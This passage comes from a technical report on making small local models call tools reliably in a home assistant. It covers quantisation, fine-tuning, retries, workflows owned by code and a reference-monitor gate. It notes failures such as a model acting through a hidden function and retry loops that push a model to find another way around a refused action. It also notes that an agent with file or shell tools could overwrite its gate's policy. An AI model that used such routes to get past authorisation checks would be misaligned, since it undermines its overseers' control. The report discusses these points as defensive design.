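These agents could see the result of each command and fix their mistakes, which may have hidden some of the damage from quantisation. When the 4B model had to produce everything in a single reply, without tools, it did better at 16 bits (20%) than when quantised (12%).

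*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a steady score hiding more failed calls, in a simulated telecom help desk. Gemma 4 31B, which is too large for most homes to run, completed 66.7% of conversations successfully at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate barely changed because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per conversation. If it had allowed only two, the gap between 16 and 4 bits would have been 16.7 points.

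Almost all the wrong tool names at 4 bits were ones the model had already used at 16 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantisation mostly amplifies errors a model already makes, so it has little effect on a model that makes few of them. Qwen3.5 9B, the only model in their study small enough for this report, named a wrong tool in well under 1% of calls at both precisions.

Results for malformed calls are just as uneven, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can change in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 115 programming problems and a tool for running Python. They compressed each model to 4 bits with AWQ and with GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share of calls that broke the required format was 3.8% at 16 bits, 5.9% with AWQ and 3.4% with GPTQ. Devstral,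 a 24-billion-parameter model, broke the format in most of its calls at every precision: 76.9% at 16 bits, 69.3% with AWQ and 96.5% with GPTQ.

Neither method caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but Qwen2.5-Coder 7B ran code more often with AWQ. At 16 bits it solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. With AWQ it solved none without running code and 25 after running some. The prompt told the agent to test its code, so the extra calls weren't mistakes. In a home assistant, though, a model that calls tools more readily might also act on more requests that should produce no call.

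### Recovery depends on the prompt

Tools sometimes fail temporarily, for example when a lamp drops off the network for a second. Hu tested whether 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models would try again. The 20 tasks involved looking up orders, customers and discounts, and one call in each run failed the first time but worked if the model repeated it. Hu wrote five prompts with the same tools and output format but different instructions. The table shows how many points better the 8-bit version recovered, on tasks that both versions could complete when nothing failed:

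| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a worked example | +20.2 | +8.3 |
| Prose, first version | +3.9 | −3.3 |
| Prose, second version | +4.4 | −10.0 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | −50.0 |
| Terse commands | 0 | +35.0 |

The 4-bit Qwen model recovered far more often than the 8-bit one when the prompt used numbered rules, but less often when it used terse commands. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, although each rests on only ten tasks. The prompts also differed in content, because only the original told the model to try repeatedly before declaring a tool permanently broken.

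With the original prompt, Llama recovered from 83% of failures at 5 bits and above, but from only 56% at 4 and 3 bits, which looks like a threshold at 4 bits. With the first prose prompt at 3 bits, it recovered from none of 32 failures, and in 31 of them it gave up and reported the tool as broken. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have seen the apparent threshold but missed the much worse result at 3 bits.

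Whether the 8-bit or 4-bit version scores higher can also depend on how strictly the program reads the output. Hu's program accepted an arithmetic expression such as `200.0 * 0.5` where the instructions asked for a number. With the terse prompt, 30 of the 8-bit Llama's 38 successes depended on this, as did 3 of the 4-bit version's 20. Over all 20 tasks, the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead under the tolerant rule and 15 points behind under a strict one.

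### Choosing and testing a file

For a model with roughly four to nine billion parameters, 4 bits is a reasonable starting point. The studies that compare it with 16 bits find no reliable loss in completed tasks, and the memory it saves can be used for a larger model. These studies don't establish that 4 bits is harmless, because their samples are small and a score can stay stable even when more calls are rejected. Three bits may work but leaves no margin for error, and the 2-bit files in these tests were useless for agents.

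The studies provide very little evidence on over-actuation. PolAgentBench has one task that checks for an unauthorised side effect, and both Bielik models passed it at 3 bits and failed it at 2. None of the studies tested models at different precisions on a large set of requests that no tool could serve, so it is unclear whether Qwen3.5 4B, which did not act on most of the requests it could have served in the home-automation test at about 4 bits, would act more readily at 8.

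A developer has to test the exact file that will run, since "4-bit" covers several recipes and methods. Even the home-automation test mixed models trained to tolerate 4-bit weights with models compressed afterwards. The test should use the real prompt, chat template, parser and sampling settings, because changing any of these can outweigh a change of precision. Besides the accuracy of the calls, it should count:

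- calls on requests that no tool can serve, and possible requests that the model ignores
- calls that the program rejects, even if a later attempt succeeds
- replies that report an action when no tool ran

The most efficient way to compare an 8-bit file with a 4-bit file is to run the same requests through both and apply McNemar's test. If all the changes are in one direction, five aren't quite enough for significance but six are (p = 0.031), as with the hosted and local models in the home-automation test. A test with 100 requests therefore can't confirm a loss of less than six points, and confirming a loss of one point would take about 600 requests even if every change were for the worse.

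Some systems switch between model files while running, so both files need test results. CarbonCall starts with an 8-bit model and switches to Q4_K_M when generation falls below 80% of its initial speed, which usually happens when the system cuts its power use because the grid's carbon intensity has risen. In one test week, the 8-bit file handled 45.6% of requests. Paramanayakam and colleagues report speed, power and emissions, but not the accuracy of either file. In a house that used this method, the same command could produce a different tool call when the grid's carbon intensity changed.

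## Training a small model on its own set of tools

A general tool-calling model has to work with functions it has never seen, so it depends on their descriptions. A model for the example house needs only four functions, and its developers know all of them before training starts. The arguments are limited too. `set_light` takes one of two lamps and one of 101 brightness levels, which makes 202 possible calls. Most of the variety is in how people phrase their requests, and fine-tuning can train the model on examples of different phrasings.

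In its announcement of *FunctionGemma*, a 270-million-parameter model for tool calling, Google recommends the model to developers who have a defined set of actions and are ready to fine-tune. According to Google's *FunctionGemma model card*, training the model on a set of phone commands raised its accuracy on them from 58% to 85%. The resulting file is 288 MB.

Training can also teach a model which tool to choose when the tool descriptions don't settle it. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks about the travel policy. A general model may search the web, even though the company wants it to search internal documents.

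### Preparing the examples and the adapter

Each training example pairs a request with the tool call that the model should write. Developers can write some pairs themselves and generate the rest with a larger model, giving it details of an invented house so that no private data leaves the real one. The examples should range from direct commands, such as "dim the lamp", to indirect requests, such as "it's too bright in here".

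Training a model on descriptions of its tools works less well than training it on example requests. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained Gemma 4 E4B on about 500 facts and questions about a set of industrial tools, and a larger model rated its plans 2.59 out of 5. With about 1,200 examples of requests and plans, the rating was 3.90, though the second set was also bigger.

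Generated answers need checking. Zhou and colleagues removed a tool from the answer key when the request didn't call for it, because leaving it in would teach the model to make unnecessary calls.

Some training examples should pair a request, such as "turn off the TV" or "unlock the garage", with no tool call. If the prompt will include the tool list, developers can also remove `set_light` from the list in some examples and make declining the correct answer to "dim the living room lamp". This helps train the model to base its answer on the list.

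Developers have to separate the test requests before generating paraphrases. Otherwise, "dim the lamp" may end up in the training set and "please dim the lamp" in the test set. Shemla and colleagues therefore kept all versions of a scenario in the same set. Ji warns that splitting a sorted file in half without shuffling can train the model on one tool and test it on another.

Developers usually train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model alone. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the training program freezes each weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, A and B:

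new weights = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. A square matrix 2,560 wide has about 6.55 million weights. Rank 32 means that A and B are each 32 wide on their narrow side, so together they have 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 weights, or 2.5% as many as the full matrix. QLoRA saves more memory by quantising the frozen weights. Shemla and colleagues trained their Gemma adapter this way in 56 minutes on one data-centre GPU, which cost about $3.70 at their hourly rate.

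### Twenty questions and two tools

A Google tutorial trains FunctionGemma to choose between two tools, one that searches a company's internal documents and one that searches the public web. It uses 40 questions, half for training and half for testing, and the model goes through the training half eight times. The training updates all of the model's weights, which is practical for a model this small. The tutorial prints every answer the model gives before and after training.

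| Answer to the 20 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool only | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong tool | 1 | 4 |
| Both tools | 2 | 0 |
| No call | 15 | 0 |

After training, the model no longer over-refused, but it made more wrong choices. It sent all ten company questions to the internal search, but also four of the ten public ones, including one about how to undo a git commit. With only 20 questions, a score of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy from 56% to 94%.

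The score also measures only whether the model named the right tool. When asked about paystubs on the ADP portal, the trained model searched for the "API portal", and this still counted as correct. One of the four errors is also debatable. The answer key lists web search as the right tool for a question about Dockerfile best practices, but the tutorial says that a company would usually want a similar question about Python to go to its internal documents first. Developers need to decide where such questions should go before they label the data.

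Neither half includes a question that no tool could handle. The trained model called a tool every time, which was right for this test, but it might also call one for a request that none of its tools can handle, such as "turn off the TV".

### Separate adapters for tools and arguments

In *AgentFlux*, Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) first showed that choosing the tool was a bigger problem for Qwen2.5-7B than writing the arguments. They gave the model multi-step tasks from MCP-Bench with 12 file-management tools, and GPT-5 judged what share of the expected tool results it produced. Qwen scored 16% on its own. The score rose to 28.8% when the larger GPT-5-mini wrote the arguments, and to 60.8% when GPT-5-mini instead chose the tools and Qwen wrote the arguments.

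They then trained one adapter to choose among the tools and a separate adapter for each tool to write its arguments. GPT-5-mini generated 1,000 requests per tool and carried them out, and the records of those runs became the training data. The training program counted errors only in the tool's name for the selection adapter and only in the arguments for the others. When the system runs, it loads the selection adapter, reads the chosen name, and swaps in the adapter for that tool.

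A single ordinary adapter trained on the same data raised the file-management score from 16% to 39%, and the separate adapters raised it to 61.5%. The 46% improvement that Kadekodi and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points. On tools for the note-taking service Notion, the score rose from 33.4% to 71.8%, although a compressed 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering scored 85.6%. Reasoning models took 10 to 20 times as long.

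These tests had 50 tasks per set of tools, and they left out tasks that write data because the judge couldn't score the written content objectively. A home assistant mostly changes things, so the results are little evidence of how reliably a model trained this way would operate a lock.

### Leaving the tool list out of the prompt

Once a model has learned its tools, it may not need their descriptions in the prompt. Shemla and colleagues tested this with 23 tools for monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment. The full prompt had about 2,400 tokens, including about 2,200 for the tool descriptions. The prompt without them had about 128.

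The untrained Gemma model had an F1 score of 0.47 for choosing tools when given the list of tools, and zero without it. After training on about 1,741 examples, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 without the list, depending on the run. Qwen3-4B scored 0.61. Shemla and colleagues didn't test a trained model with the list, so it isn't clear whether removing the list helped or the training alone explains the improvement. The test scored written plans for only 30 scenarios. In a pilot that carried out ten plans, seven succeeded.

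The models also lost some general ability. On 100 multiple-choice questions unrelated to the tools, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3-4B's from 75% to 46%. A program can limit this loss by loading the adapter only for tool calls. AgentFlux works similarly, using the original model to first decide which application a request concerns.

Removing 2,272 tokens from the prompt would save FunctionGemma only 1.3 seconds per request on a recent Samsung phone, where it processes 1,718 tokens a second. A larger model would save more time. But a server that keeps the processed tool list in memory avoids most of the same delay, and the model doesn't have to be trained to memorize the tools.

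### Learning to choose from unfamiliar tools

Zhou and colleagues tried to train a skill that would still work when the registered tools changed. Their models still search for tools at each step of a request, so the tool descriptions stay in the prompt. They first trained the models on worked examples written by a large model, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward.

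The reward for choosing a tool is 1 for exactly the right one and 0 otherwise. The reward for splitting a request is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of steps whose search finds a needed tool. Recall is the average credit for the needed tools, where each tool's credit is 1 divided by its rank in the results. Suppose the model splits "dim the lamp and lock the door" into two steps, and the right tool ranks first in the first search and second in the other. Precision is 1 and recall is (1 + 1/2) ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the reward is about 0.86.

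Training used one collection of 1,419 tools. The trained 4-billion-parameter model selected exactly the right set of tools for 40.3% of new requests from that collection, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models were within three percentage points of it. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model did on other collections without retraining. The last column gives the best result from prompting the much larger Llama-4-Maverick.

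| Test collection | Qwen3-8B untrained | Qwen3-8B trained | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G2, 11,474 mostly new tools | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla, machine-learning models | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT, mathematics, tables and images | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench, several tools per request | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

The skill does transfer, but the scores are far too low for a system that acts without checks. Zhou and colleagues say the models are not validated for agents that take consequential actions. They haven't released the models, so a developer would have to repeat the training, which used eight data-centre GPUs.

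### New wordings and changed tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested how much a trained model depends on the exact conditions of its training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers and ticket prices. One version imitated worked examples, and the other used reinforcement learning. They then changed the wording of the requests, or changed the tool for adult ticket prices, `get_adult_cost_by_name`. These are the shares of tasks answered correctly:

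| Condition | Untrained | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Colloquial or vague requests | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Irrelevant detail in requests | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool renamed `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 30.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Tool renamed `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.2% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Tool renamed `Tool_r6t7` | 21.6% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
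| Old name kept for a different job | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% |

Both trained versions beat the untrained model in every row, even when conditions changed. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning holds up better when tools change, and the lower rows support that. With new wordings, however, the other trained version lost 4 to 7 points, while the reinforcement learning version lost 17 to 30.

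Reusing an old name did the most damage. In that test, the description of `get_adult_cost_by_name` said it was no longer for ticket prices, and another tool did that job. Training on worked examples raised the rate of calls to the old tool from 1.6% to 23.4%. In the house, the equivalent would be changing `set_thermostat` from Celsius to Fahrenheit without renaming it. A model trained on the Celsius version might keep writing 21, and a schema that allowed 21 would accept it. If the changed tool gets a new name, a registry lookup will reject calls to the old name.

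Keeping a tool's name is safer if the tool still does the same job. *TabAgent* (2026) uses a trained classifier instead of a language model to shortlist tools. Swapping tool names for synonyms cut the classifier's score from 0.793 to 0.364 when the tools also lost their record of past use, but made almost no difference when the record carried over. Developers using a language model can get a similar benefit by showing the model the old name and having code translate it to the new one.

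In the same study, removing tools did not hurt the classifier, and removing half of the irrelevant ones raised its score to 0.846. A language model is less predictable because it can still write the name of a removed tool if it learned that name in training, as xLAM did when it ordered shares through a hidden function. The program therefore has to delete the tool from the registry as well as from the prompt.

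Training on varied names makes a model less dependent on any one of them. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains models on several versions of the same interface. It also tests replacing every tool name with a neutral identifier, which forces the model to rely on descriptions. With neutral names, its largest model lost only 0.3 points when the original tool list was corrupted. But neutral names hurt performance when the original names were helpful, as the `Tool_r6t7` row shows. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* instead uses a renaming method that relies on familiar names and needs no training.

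### Keeping the ability to decline

Lv and colleagues also tested what the model did when a necessary tool failed permanently and there was no alternative. The correct response was that the task couldn't be finished. The untrained model gave this response 12.2% of the time. After training on worked examples, the rate fell to between 0% and 0.3%, because every example ended in success.

Adding examples that ended in refusal raised the refusal rate to 99.2%. Adding only examples of renamed tools or recoverable errors left it at about 2%, so training on other problems didn't teach the model to refuse. A mixture of all three kinds, making up 30% of the training data, raised the rate to 99.6%. That model also kept about 96% of its usual accuracy when an old tool name had a new function, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

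This result doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well when no tool fits the request. A model that stops after an explicit error message might still turn off a lamp when someone asks it to turn off the television, because it receives no error in that case. Developers also need training examples of such requests, along with similar ones that a tool can serve, and they should measure over-actuation and over-refusal separately after each round of training.

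### Upkeep and the cheaper alternative

Adding a tool to AgentFlux means retraining the shared selection adapter and training a new adapter for the tool's arguments. Kadekodi and colleagues automated the process, which takes under ten hours. They consider this acceptable because tool sets change slowly. Of the three sets they used, the one from the project-management service monday.com had gained one tool in five months, and the other two had gained none.

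A house may get new devices more often than that, but a new lamp is only another permitted value for `set_light`. The model doesn't need retraining if the prompt lists the devices and the model has learned to copy their names from it. A model that works without the list would have to learn each new lamp. After any retraining, the developer has to repeat the tests on the old tools, using the quantised file that will run.

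A shortlist takes less work than training when the registry is large or changes often, because adding a tool only means indexing one more description. A shortlist alone may be enough, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B in Caldeira's test. But when Kadekodi and colleagues cut the choice from 30 tools to 12, Qwen2.5-7B's score on multi-step tasks rose only from 10.4% to 16%, and most of the later improvement came from training.

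A developer can find out whether to improve the search or fine-tune the model by testing the model before fine-tuning, using short lists of tools that always include the right one. If it usually chooses correctly, better search will help more than fine-tuning. If it often chooses wrongly from a list of four, as in the example house, the list can't get much shorter, so fine-tuning is the better choice.

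## Chains of calls, retries and workflows owned by code

Fine-tuning and shorter lists make a single call more accurate, but some requests need several calls in a row. If a resident of the example house says "get the house ready for the night", the model might list the devices, dim the living room lamp, turn off the hall lamp, lower the heating and lock the front door. The request fails if any of these five steps goes wrong.

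### How errors compound

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nothing repairs them, the chance that all steps in a five-step chain succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% per step, it is 59%. Real errors aren't fully independent. If they cluster in a few kinds of request, more requests succeed than the formula predicts. But later steps may be harder because the prompt has grown, which would lower the success rate.

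A retry helps only if code can tell that a step failed. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, and d the share of errors that code can detect. If the program allows one retry, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the chance of getting a step right becomes:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Errors that code can detect | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.75% | 98.8% |
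| Half | 97.4% | 87.5% |
| None | 95% | 77.4% |

Code can detect malformed calls, invented tool names and error messages from tools. But a valid call for the wrong lamp succeeds, so the program moves on to the next step without using any of its retries. If half the errors are undetectable, even unlimited retries would raise the five-step success rate only to 88%.

### Forge and its guardrails

Zambelli (2026), in *Forge*, uses the 77% figure to motivate a set of guardrails for local models. Forge is an open-source Python framework that sits between the model and its tools. In its fullest mode, it works as follows:

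1. Forge checks each reply for a registered tool name and a well-formed call.
2. If the call is in the wrong format, such as JSON inside a code fence, a lenient parser tries to extract it.
3. If that fails, Forge adds a message describing the mistake and runs the model again, up to three times by default.
4. If the developer has listed required steps or prerequisites, Forge enforces them. For example, it can insist that the model read a file before editing it.
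5. If a tool returns an error, the model sees the error and can try again.
6. Forge trims old messages so that the conversation fits in memory.

The last step matters because two common serving programs, Ollama and Llamafile, move work to the main processor without warning when the graphics card's memory is full. Zambelli reports in *Show HN*, the post that launched Forge on the forum Hacker News, that this makes the model 10 to 100 times slower. Forge also saves space in later prompts by leaving out the model's earlier reasoning. Forge (2026) found no measurable loss of quality from this in about 170,000 test runs.

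Forge also makes some hidden failures detectable. A search that finds nothing often returns an ordinary value, so the program marks the step as complete and passes the empty result along. Forge lets developers report that case as an error, which the model can then respond to.

A retry message can cause over-actuation. If the user says "turn off the TV" and the model correctly replies that there isn't one, a message that it must call a tool makes it more likely to turn off something else, such as the lamp. Forge's proxy, a simpler mode that works with existing software, adds a tool called `respond` for ordinary replies. The model can then decline with a valid tool call, much as it can with the `no_call` entry in a grammar.

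### Results that change with the version

Forge's published scores come from several test suites, and they aren't directly comparable. These are the figures for models with eight billion parameters:

| Source | Scenarios in the suite | Without Forge | With Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference abstract | 9 | not given | 99% |
| Launch post | 18 | about 53% | 99.3% |
| Version 0.4.1 | 22 | about 38% | about 99% |
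| Version 0.6.0 | 26 | not given | 86.5% |
| Version 0.7.1 | 26 | single digits | 84% |

The 26 scenarios are the original 18 plus eight harder ones. A model that passed 53% of the original scenarios and none of the harder ones would still score about 37% overall, so the harder scenarios alone can't explain the drop to single digits. The model, the serving software or the definition of "without Forge" must have changed as well.

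The early suite was also too easy to distinguish between good models. In the launch post, the local model with Forge finished within one point of Claude Sonnet with Forge, which scored 100%. On the 26 scenarios, Forge's release page lists 84% for the local model and 98% for Sonnet 4.6, a gap of 14 points. Forge raises completion rates in both suites, but the claim that it nearly closes the gap with hosted models holds only for the early suite.

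Zambelli also switched off one guardrail at a time. Without the retry messages, scores fell by 24 to 49 points, and without error recovery they fell by about 10. Step enforcement mattered only for models that were bad at keeping steps in order. Lenient parsing made no significant difference, although it had recovered nearly all the usable calls in the test by Shahriar and Mastoi. This is probably because Forge can retry when a call doesn't parse, while that test gave each model only one attempt.

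Without the retry mechanism, every model, including the hosted ones, scored 0% on recovering from errors. If the program ends the task at the first error, no model gets a chance to recover, so the score reflects the program's design.

The serving software had an even larger effect than the guardrails. Mistral-Nemo 12B scored 7% on one serving program with built-in function calling and 83% on another with the tools described in the prompt. A developer who sees very low scores should try a second serving setup before replacing the model.

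### Retries that can't succeed

The retry formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the model would write the same call again. Adding the error message changes the prompt, but sometimes the model still writes the same call.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five such control programs, known as harnesses. In one run, the model tried to list a directory whose path contained a space, and the command failed. The model then made 274 directory-listing calls, 273 of them identical. Each failure added 113 tokens to the prompt, which grew from 1,844 to 32,767 tokens before the run stopped.

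Another harness disabled a call that the model kept repeating. The model attempted it ten more times, so the harness cut the context from 7,033 to 2,237 tokens, and the model then finished the task. Removing the failed attempts from the prompt probably helped, because a long record of the same call makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Some tasks are too hard for the model. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model at about four bits per weight to write code changes in a strict format, and gave it specific guidance after each formatting failure. Retries recovered none of the rejected changes, although the researchers had predicted they would recover 20 to 40%.

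Retrying the tool has similar limits. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tools that report success but return bad results. Sending every call twice and keeping the second result helped only when the fault cleared within a call or two. The paper's own method, which makes extra queries to check the outcome, took 18.9 seconds per faulty run, compared with 9.2 seconds with no checks and 47.2 seconds with a language model as judge. In the house, code could detect a jammed bolt without another model call by reading the lock's state after `set_lock` reports success.

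Retry limits can also multiply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 design decisions in such programs and tests them on Joshi's own harness. In that harness, the code that sends requests to the model tried three times in each of six rounds, so one failure could lead to 18 requests. Joshi recommends a single limit on the total time and number of attempts.

### Letting code own the sequence

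A developer who knows the steps in advance can take most of the decisions away from the model. A state machine is a list of stages, with rules for what can happen in each one and which stage comes next. For the night routine, it could work like this:

1. Code calls `list_devices`.
2. The model sees only `set_light` and chooses the lamps and brightness levels.
3. The model sees only `set_thermostat` and chooses a temperature.
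4. Code calls `set_lock` to lock the front door.
5. Code reports which calls succeeded.

The model can't skip the lock or finish early, because it doesn't control the order. If it gets each of its two stages right 95% of the time, the routine succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 77%. If the residents also store their preferred settings, the model only has to recognise the request, and the routine succeeds 95% of the time. But a single misunderstanding then triggers the whole routine.

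*ToolGate* (2026) sets one condition to check before each tool call and another to check after it. The call runs only if the first holds, and the program adds the result to its record only if the second holds. For example, the lock stage might require a sensor to show that the door is closed before the call, and the lock to report that it is locked afterwards. If the second condition fails, the routine stops with an accurate record instead of continuing as if the door were secure.

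Measurements of state machines with small models are scarce. In a comment under Zambelli's launch post, the developer of a similar system reports that 13-billion-parameter models went from completing about 20% of a selection of coding tasks to all of them. The developer doesn't give the number of tasks. The system also repaired malformed calls and rejected oversized edits, so the state machine's share of the gain is unknown.

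### Sorting the tools into layers

Developers can't write a state machine for every request. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETO, a method that works out a rough order of tool calls for each request. RETO is designed for models without special training in tool use.

A small neural network, separate from the language model, takes the request and the tool descriptions as input and assigns each tool to one of five layers, numbered 0 to 4. For each tool, it estimates the probabilities that the tool belongs later than layer 0, later than layer 1, later than layer 2 and later than layer 3. The layer number is the count of probabilities above 0.5, so a tool with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 goes in layer 2.

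The program then works through the layers in order. The language model sees only the tools in the current layer and the results from earlier ones, and it decides how often to call each tool and with what arguments. Code checks every call against the schema. If a call fails, code first tries a simple edit, then asks the model for a correction, and checks the new version before running it. Each request gets at most five repairs, which stay out of the main conversation. The model writes its final answer from a summary of the results.

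Zhe and colleagues tested RETO on 765 tasks that use simulated web services, and GPT-4o judged whether each task was complete. They compared RETO with ReAct, in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result, and with DFSDT, which explores a tree of possible call sequences.

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT | RETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 12.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
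| ToolLLaMA-7B, trained for these tools | 33.0% | 47.1% | not tested |

With RETO, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one trained for the benchmark. It also used 70 to 85% fewer tokens than ToolLLaMA with DFSDT, although part of that difference may come from the models. Qwen2.5 3B did almost as well as the 7B version, while the 0.5B version struggled. Removing either the layers or the repairs lowered the scores. About half of the tasks still failed, and RETO can't revise a wrong early decision.

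RETO's simplest repair, deleting any argument that isn't in the schema, also carries a risk. If the model asks to turn the heating down and adds `delay_minutes: 30`, but the tool has no such argument, the heating goes down immediately. Joshi recommends repairing a malformed call only when it has exactly one possible meaning. A call with the tool name in the wrong field, like the one the 7B Polish model wrote, usually meets that condition, but a call with a missing lamp name doesn't.

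### Planning first, then running the plan

ReAct needs a model run after every tool result. Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, has the model write the whole plan at the start and lets code carry it out:

1. The model writes a list of calls, along with its assumptions and rules for small adjustments. It can mark an argument for code to fill in from an earlier result.
2. Code calculates a risk score for the plan. If the risk is low, it ignores the adjustment rules and runs the plan as written.
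3. Code runs the calls, using fixed rules for any retries.
4. Code calculates a trust score, which starts at 1 and falls with each failed call, empty result or adjustment.
5. If the score is too low or a serious failure has occurred, the model rewrites the plan once and code runs the new version.
6. The model writes an answer from the results.

This takes two model runs, or three with a rewritten plan, however many tools are involved. These counts exclude any runs in which the program asks the model to correct a plan that doesn't parse. Tool calls are also limited. If the original and rewritten plans each have five steps, and each step allows one retry, the program can make at most (5 + 5) × 2 = 20 tool calls.

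Enabe compared this method with ReAct on six sets of questions, using four hosted models and two Wikipedia tools. It gave more exact answers in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. It was ahead by an average of 26.5 points on trivia questions, but behind by about 13 on questions that required several linked searches. For example, to find out which university a film's director attended, the model has to identify the director before it can plan the next search. In a house, a fixed plan suits "lock up for the night" better than "find out why the hall is cold and fix it".

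These results are weak evidence for small local models, because Enabe didn't test any. Each combination had only 50 questions and one run. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ReAct got none of the 50 questions right on one set of real search queries, which suggests a problem with the setup or the scoring. GPT-4o-Mini did better with the plan on all six sets, which fits the idea that weaker models benefit more from a fixed structure.

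### When a retry repeats the action

Repeating a Wikipedia search is harmless, but repeating an action may not be. Suppose the house gets a garage door with a single button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. The program presses the button and the door starts to open, but the confirmation gets lost on the network. The program treats this as a failure and presses the button again, which closes the door.

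A command may still take effect after the program reports a timeout. Joshi gave a command a three-second limit, and the program reported a timeout, but the command kept running and completed its action.

Tools that set a fixed value are safer to repeat. Setting a lamp to 40% twice has the same result as doing it once, whereas repeating "10% brighter" raises the brightness again. Even with a fixed value, a late retry can undo a newer change. If the program unlocks the front door but doesn't receive confirmation, and a resident then locks it by hand, a late retry unlocks it again.

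A unique request key, often called an idempotency key, prevents these repeats:

1. Before the first attempt, the program creates a random key for the step and records it in a log with the call.
2. It sends the key to the tool along with the call.
3. If the key is new, the tool performs the action and stores the result under that key.
4. If the program retries, it sends the same key. The tool recognises it and returns the stored result without acting again.

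The program has to create the key, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt. Each step should have its own key, rather than one derived from the text of the call, since a resident may legitimately press the garage button twice in one evening. If the model rewrites a call after an error, the program should keep the old key only if the arguments are unchanged. If they have changed, it must first check whether the earlier call took effect.

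A key doesn't prevent every duplicate. When xLAM ordered the same shares twice, the second call came in a new turn of the conversation, and a program that creates new keys each turn would have treated it as a new order. Many household devices don't support keys. A program controlling one can avoid sending the same command twice, but a crash can leave it unclear whether the device acted. Joshi recommends recording the outcome as unknown and checking before repeating the call. For the garage, that means reading a door sensor, or asking a resident if there is no sensor.

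### A repaired call still needs permission

Retries and fixed workflows make it more likely that a call runs, whether or not it should. If someone on the porch asks to unlock the front door and the model leaves a bracket out of the call, the door stays locked unless a repair layer adds the bracket. Zambelli describes Forge's job as reliably executing what the model decides to do, and leaves other software to decide what the model should do. RETO calls its schema check a gate, but the check covers only the form of a call, not whether the person speaking is allowed to make it.

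The authorisation check therefore has to come after the repair and examine the exact call that will run. It also has to examine every retry, since the model may change the arguments. The program needs to handle a refusal differently from an ordinary error. If it returns "permission denied" as one more failure to fix, the retry loop will prompt the model to look for another way to do what was refused.

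## The gate between a proposed call and its execution

The gate decides whether a proposed call may run, and its design comes from computer security research of the 1970s.

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use something protected, such as a file. A reference monitor has three requirements:

- Every attempt must pass through it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this a general principle in 1975, under the name complete mediation. In the example house, no code may reach the lamps, the heating or the lock except through the gate.
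- The program it checks must not be able to alter it.
- It must be simple enough for people to verify.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply this to language models. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, a deterministic check approves or rejects it, and trusted code turns an approved proposal into a real tool call.

Developers can break the second requirement by accident if they also give the assistant a tool that writes files or runs shell commands, because the assistant may be able to use it to overwrite the gate's policy file. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses ordinary Python objects to keep its policy out of the agent's reach, but warns that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Running the gate as a separate process, under an account that the assistant's tools can't use,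 gives better protection.

The house meets the third requirement easily. `set_light` accepts 202 different calls, `set_lock` two and `list_devices` one. If `set_thermostat` takes whole degrees from 16 to 30, it accepts 15, for a total of 220. Suppose the rules depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether the request came from a resident, whether it is after midnight and whether a resident has confirmed the call. That makes 220 × 8 = 1,760 cases. A test program can run all of them in moments, whereas nobody can test a language model on every sentence a resident might say.

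### The gate as a function

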